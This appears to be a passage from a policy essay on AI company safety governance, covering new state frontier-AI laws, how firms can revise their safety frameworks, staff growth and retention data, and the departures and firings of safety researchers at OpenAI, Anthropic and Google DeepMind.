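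New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, it requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

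Companies still have considerable freedom over what their frameworks say. In California, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Suppose Halden AI were large enough for the law to apply, and its framework required the review board to vote on every launch. Halden could be fined for launching without a vote in March. If in April it published and justified a revised framework that only required it to inform the board, it could inform the board and launch without a vote in May and still comply.

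A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that regulators enforce. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that where legal requirements differ from the policy, it will meet them through separate compliance frameworks. California's law may therefore not cover everything in the policy, and Anthropic could weaken some of its voluntary promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

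The states' laws might not last either. Congress has debated overriding them, and Amodei argues that any federal law should let states go further in most areas. If the Illinois audits begin as planned, they could expose failures that don't show up in published frameworks, such as Halden's mislabeled "updates". An auditor with access to internal records could compare the launches with the rule, though the company would still write most of that rule.

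## Hiring criteria, staff growth and departures

A safety rule works only if the people applying it take it seriously, and in a fast-growing company most of those people are new. Suppose an AI company starts with 100 employees who all joined because they worry about dangerous AI. Each year, its headcount triples and 10% of the remaining original staff leave. After three years the company has 2,700 employees, of whom about 73 (100 × 0.9³), or 2.7%, were there at the start. Even if none of the original staff had left, they would make up only 3.7%.

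The founders' concern will therefore last only if the company keeps hiring people who share it. Early staff may recognize a like-minded applicant without a written standard, but within a year or two most interviewers are recent recruits. Suppose 10% of all staff leave each year, and commitment is four-fifths as common among each year's recruits as among the staff who choose them. The committed share of the company falls to 86% after one year, 74% after two and 64% after three. If a fixed interview standard instead ensures that 80% of recruits are committed every year, the share is still about 81% after three years.

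Training and promotion matter too. Recruits have to learn what the concern requires of them, such as when an engineer should delay a launch. They will notice whether the company promotes people who do so or only people who ship quickly.

### Growth and retention at AI companies

An AI startup can realistically triple its staff every year. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). If that figure is right, Anthropic more than tripled each year on average, and the original 85 would be less than 2% of its staff even if they had all stayed.

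The engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote on his blog that OpenAI had about 1,000 employees when he joined in May 2024 and 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30% by length of service (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). Presumably, then, about 900 of the original 1,000 remained and about 10% had left. These are one person's rounded numbers, but they closely match the invented example.

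Two companies have tried to measure retention from public information. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, uses a database of more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, its figures give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still employed two years later. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using information compiled in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. Zeki excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, and may undercount the people it does cover.

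| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in the SignalFire data means little. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its figure probably describes about a hundred people, and two more departures would have erased the lead. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

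Hires per departure can also mislead, because the ratio rises when a company hires faster, even if people leave at the same rate. A company with 100 researchers that hires 220 and loses 10 has a ratio of 22. One with 1,000 researchers that hires 200 and loses 100 has a ratio of 2, though it also lost 10% of its staff. Combining Zeki's ratios with its growth rates suggests that yearly departures equal about 7% of starting headcount at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the ratios and growth rates cover different periods, but SignalFire's figures imply similar yearly losses of about 11% and 18%.

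Anthropic therefore seems to keep people longer than OpenAI, but neither data set records why they stay. They may believe in the mission, expect their shares to gain value, or both. Moves between companies are just as hard to interpret. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, but expected some of this because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some staff also return to OpenAI. In January 2026, researchers went back there from Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, according to Fortune (2026).

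### What the companies select for

No leading AI company appears to publish its interview questions, scoring rules or promotion criteria in enough detail for outsiders to compare them from year to year. Job advertisements are a poor substitute. The research group Epoch AI counted ten openings for government sales staff at OpenAI and ten at Anthropic, of which one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic specifically targeted national security. A small research laboratory wouldn't have had these jobs, but the advertisements don't show whether the companies now care less about commitment to their missions, since a salesperson can be as committed as a researcher.

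A company can also hire many people who worry about AI but few who have run anything dangerous. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, resigned in October 2026. He wrote in a farewell essay that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, translates the passage. Robinson can't have met everyone at a company of several thousand, but he oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches, so he would probably have met such people if they had much say in launches.

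Robinson also described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI was founded in 2015, so his description fits the growth calculation.

The work at Google DeepMind changed after many of its staff had joined. By 2025 DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and set a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory were "suddenly" expected to build products for Google. DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The Stanford researchers also found higher turnover at companies that had changed the terms on which people joined. But DeepMind's staff gave other reasons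 for leaving, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chairman.

DeepMind has lost 13 of the 29 people who wrote its 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures. That sounds worse than it is, because over five years it amounts to about 11% a year, similar to the loss SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic.

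### The founding of Anthropic and the end of Superalignment

The first large departure of safety-minded staff from OpenAI led to the founding of a rival, Anthropic. Contrary Research lists Dario Amodei as OpenAI's former vice president of research and his sister Daniela as its former vice president of safety and policy. They left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several colleagues. Their shared concern about safety became a reason to join Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

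The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* attributes the founders' exit to worries about safety. It also reports that Altman, years later, said so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't suit much of traditional AI safety work. His remark makes the departures sound like a clash of temperaments, but many who left have criticized specific decisions.

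OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike explained his resignation by writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever made no such criticism when he left.

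More departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names several of those who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. At OpenAI's overall departure rate, inferred from SignalFire's figures, about 4 of the 30 would have left in eight months. By Kokotajlo's estimate, about 14 did, so ordinary turnover is an unlikely explanation.

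The company as a whole was much more stable. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI grew from roughly 770 employees to 1,700 after the attempt to remove Altman, and most of the people who were there during the attempt seemed to have stayed. On these numbers, the AGI safety group shrank from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. A company can therefore have a high overall retention rate even as the people most attached to a founding aim leave.

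Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count is an estimate. He acknowledged that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that other employees worked on the safety of current models. He could only guess at his colleagues' motives, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

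Departing staff were not always free to explain why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing equity they had already earned. After press reports revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic later acknowledged similar clauses in some of its severance agreements and said it would not enforce them. If someone left either company in those years and did not criticize it, that is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaint.

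### Reorganizations and exits since 2024

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff at least three more times. Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, and the company split up his team. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that no leading laboratory was ready for AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and reassigned all seven members. The team's leader became "chief futurist" and had no staff in that role.

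In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, left at the same time. Stan notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The merger could involve safety staff earlier in a model's development, but it also makes one executive responsible for both advancing a model and hearing objections to it.

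Other companies lost safety staff too. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, although he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, because she feared the ads could be used to manipulate people. Only Hitzig's resignation was an explicit objection to a company decision, although news stories grouped the two together.

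The reasons for a departure can also be disputed. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans to release AI erotica, according to KFGO's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell whether her objection contributed to the firing.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more informative because he had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly backed parts of what he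 said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern among AI developers' employees increases with seniority.

If Coxon and Marks are right, Anthropic has kept selecting for concern about AI, or at least promoting people who have it, but this concern no longer leads the company to stop. A belief held by staff, like a written rule, can have formal persistence without working persistence. But two months later Anthropic delayed training its next model, so the concern may still have had some effect.

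OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they violated policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni said he believed all three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts, but outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

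Robinson resigned within days. He said he left because OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems appear, an approach he thought too dangerous for more capable AI, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He is not known to have left because of the dismissals. OpenAI still has the framework he helped write, but it has lost someone who knew what the framework was meant to prevent.

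### How employees use their power

Skilled researchers are scarce enough that companies have to listen to them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must make safety a priority to keep these researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

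OpenAI instead attributes its policy change to how fast its technology is advancing. Curi's sources also think executives were responding to public criticism and trying to shape laws they could no longer avoid. Staff pressure probably contributed, but these accounts aren't enough to show how much.

Resigning in protest uses up this influence. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Coxon's post brought far more public attention to the risks of AI. But the resignation also left Anthropic with one fewer critic on its staff. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo made the related point that majority opinion and financial incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside OpenAI.

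Those incentives are large. In February 2026, Anthropic offered to let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to Sacra. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and at $965 billion in May. Excluding the $65 billion of new money in the May figure, a share gained about 137% in value in three and a half months (900 ÷ 380 ≈ 2.37). An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delayed model lowered the company's value by 10%, while one paid only a salary would lose nothing directly.

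*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that equity stakes give staff a reason to push toward profit, and that people who doubt the warnings about AI may choose employers with fewer rules and higher pay. But equity can also make dissent easier. An employee who has already sold several million dollars of shares can afford to resign or speak out, and has less to lose than one still waiting for a first chance to sell.

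More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Many of them presumably held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter is some evidence against the idea that equity reliably turns staff against safety. If all the signers had jobs of the kind Zeki counts, they would be about 6% of the people in its data. Actual support could be higher, because some sympathizers may not have wanted to sign publicly, or lower, because people who disagreed had no letter of their own. No AI company has published a staff survey that would settle the question.

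The letter also did not ask any one company to make a large sacrifice alone. Tools for slowing down don't hurt a company's business until someone uses them, and a slowdown across the industry would not hand customers to a rival. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as also holding that most measures to slow AI development must apply to the whole industry, so Anthropic employees who signed were not clearly opposing their employer. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, but no AI company's staff are publicly known to have made the same threat to get a valuable model delayed.
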